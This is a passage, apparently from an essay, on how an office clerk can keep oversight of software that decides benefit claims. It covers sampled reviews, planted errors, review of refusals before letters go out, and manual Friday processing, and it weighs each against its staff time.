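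| 3. Form opens with an answer | She reviews the day's drafts in groups by reason, and some contain planted errors | Depends on how many she opens |
| 4. Letters go out unless she objects | The same, with refusals held until she has reviewed them | Up to 4 hours a day at 24 refusals |
| 5. She gets a weekly summary | She processes claims by hand every Friday morning | 3 hours a week |

The measure for step one is the most important, because the bus driver's case went wrong there and every later measure depends on the payslips. If the clerk reviewed a batch of refusals that showed only April totals, she would approve his refusal along with the rest. Even if she had the payslips, a sample of one claim in 20 would probably miss his. But the sample would show her that employers sometimes report wages late, and she could then ask the supplier to mark every claim with two payments in one month.

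At step four, reviewing only the refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong award. The four-hour figure assumes that about a quarter or somewhat more of the 80 daily letters are refusals and that each takes ten minutes to review. The manager would have to take the clerk off the telephone for half the day, which would cost the office more than any software feature on the list.

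Planted errors would be of little use at step five, where the clerk sees only totals. The Friday mornings matter most at that step, but they depend on her having once known how to do the job. Her successor may never have opened a payslip and would first have to learn, perhaps by spending several months on ordinary claims that the software could process in seconds. The manager would be paying a full salary for work the office no longer needs, to prepare for a failure that may not happen while either of them works there.
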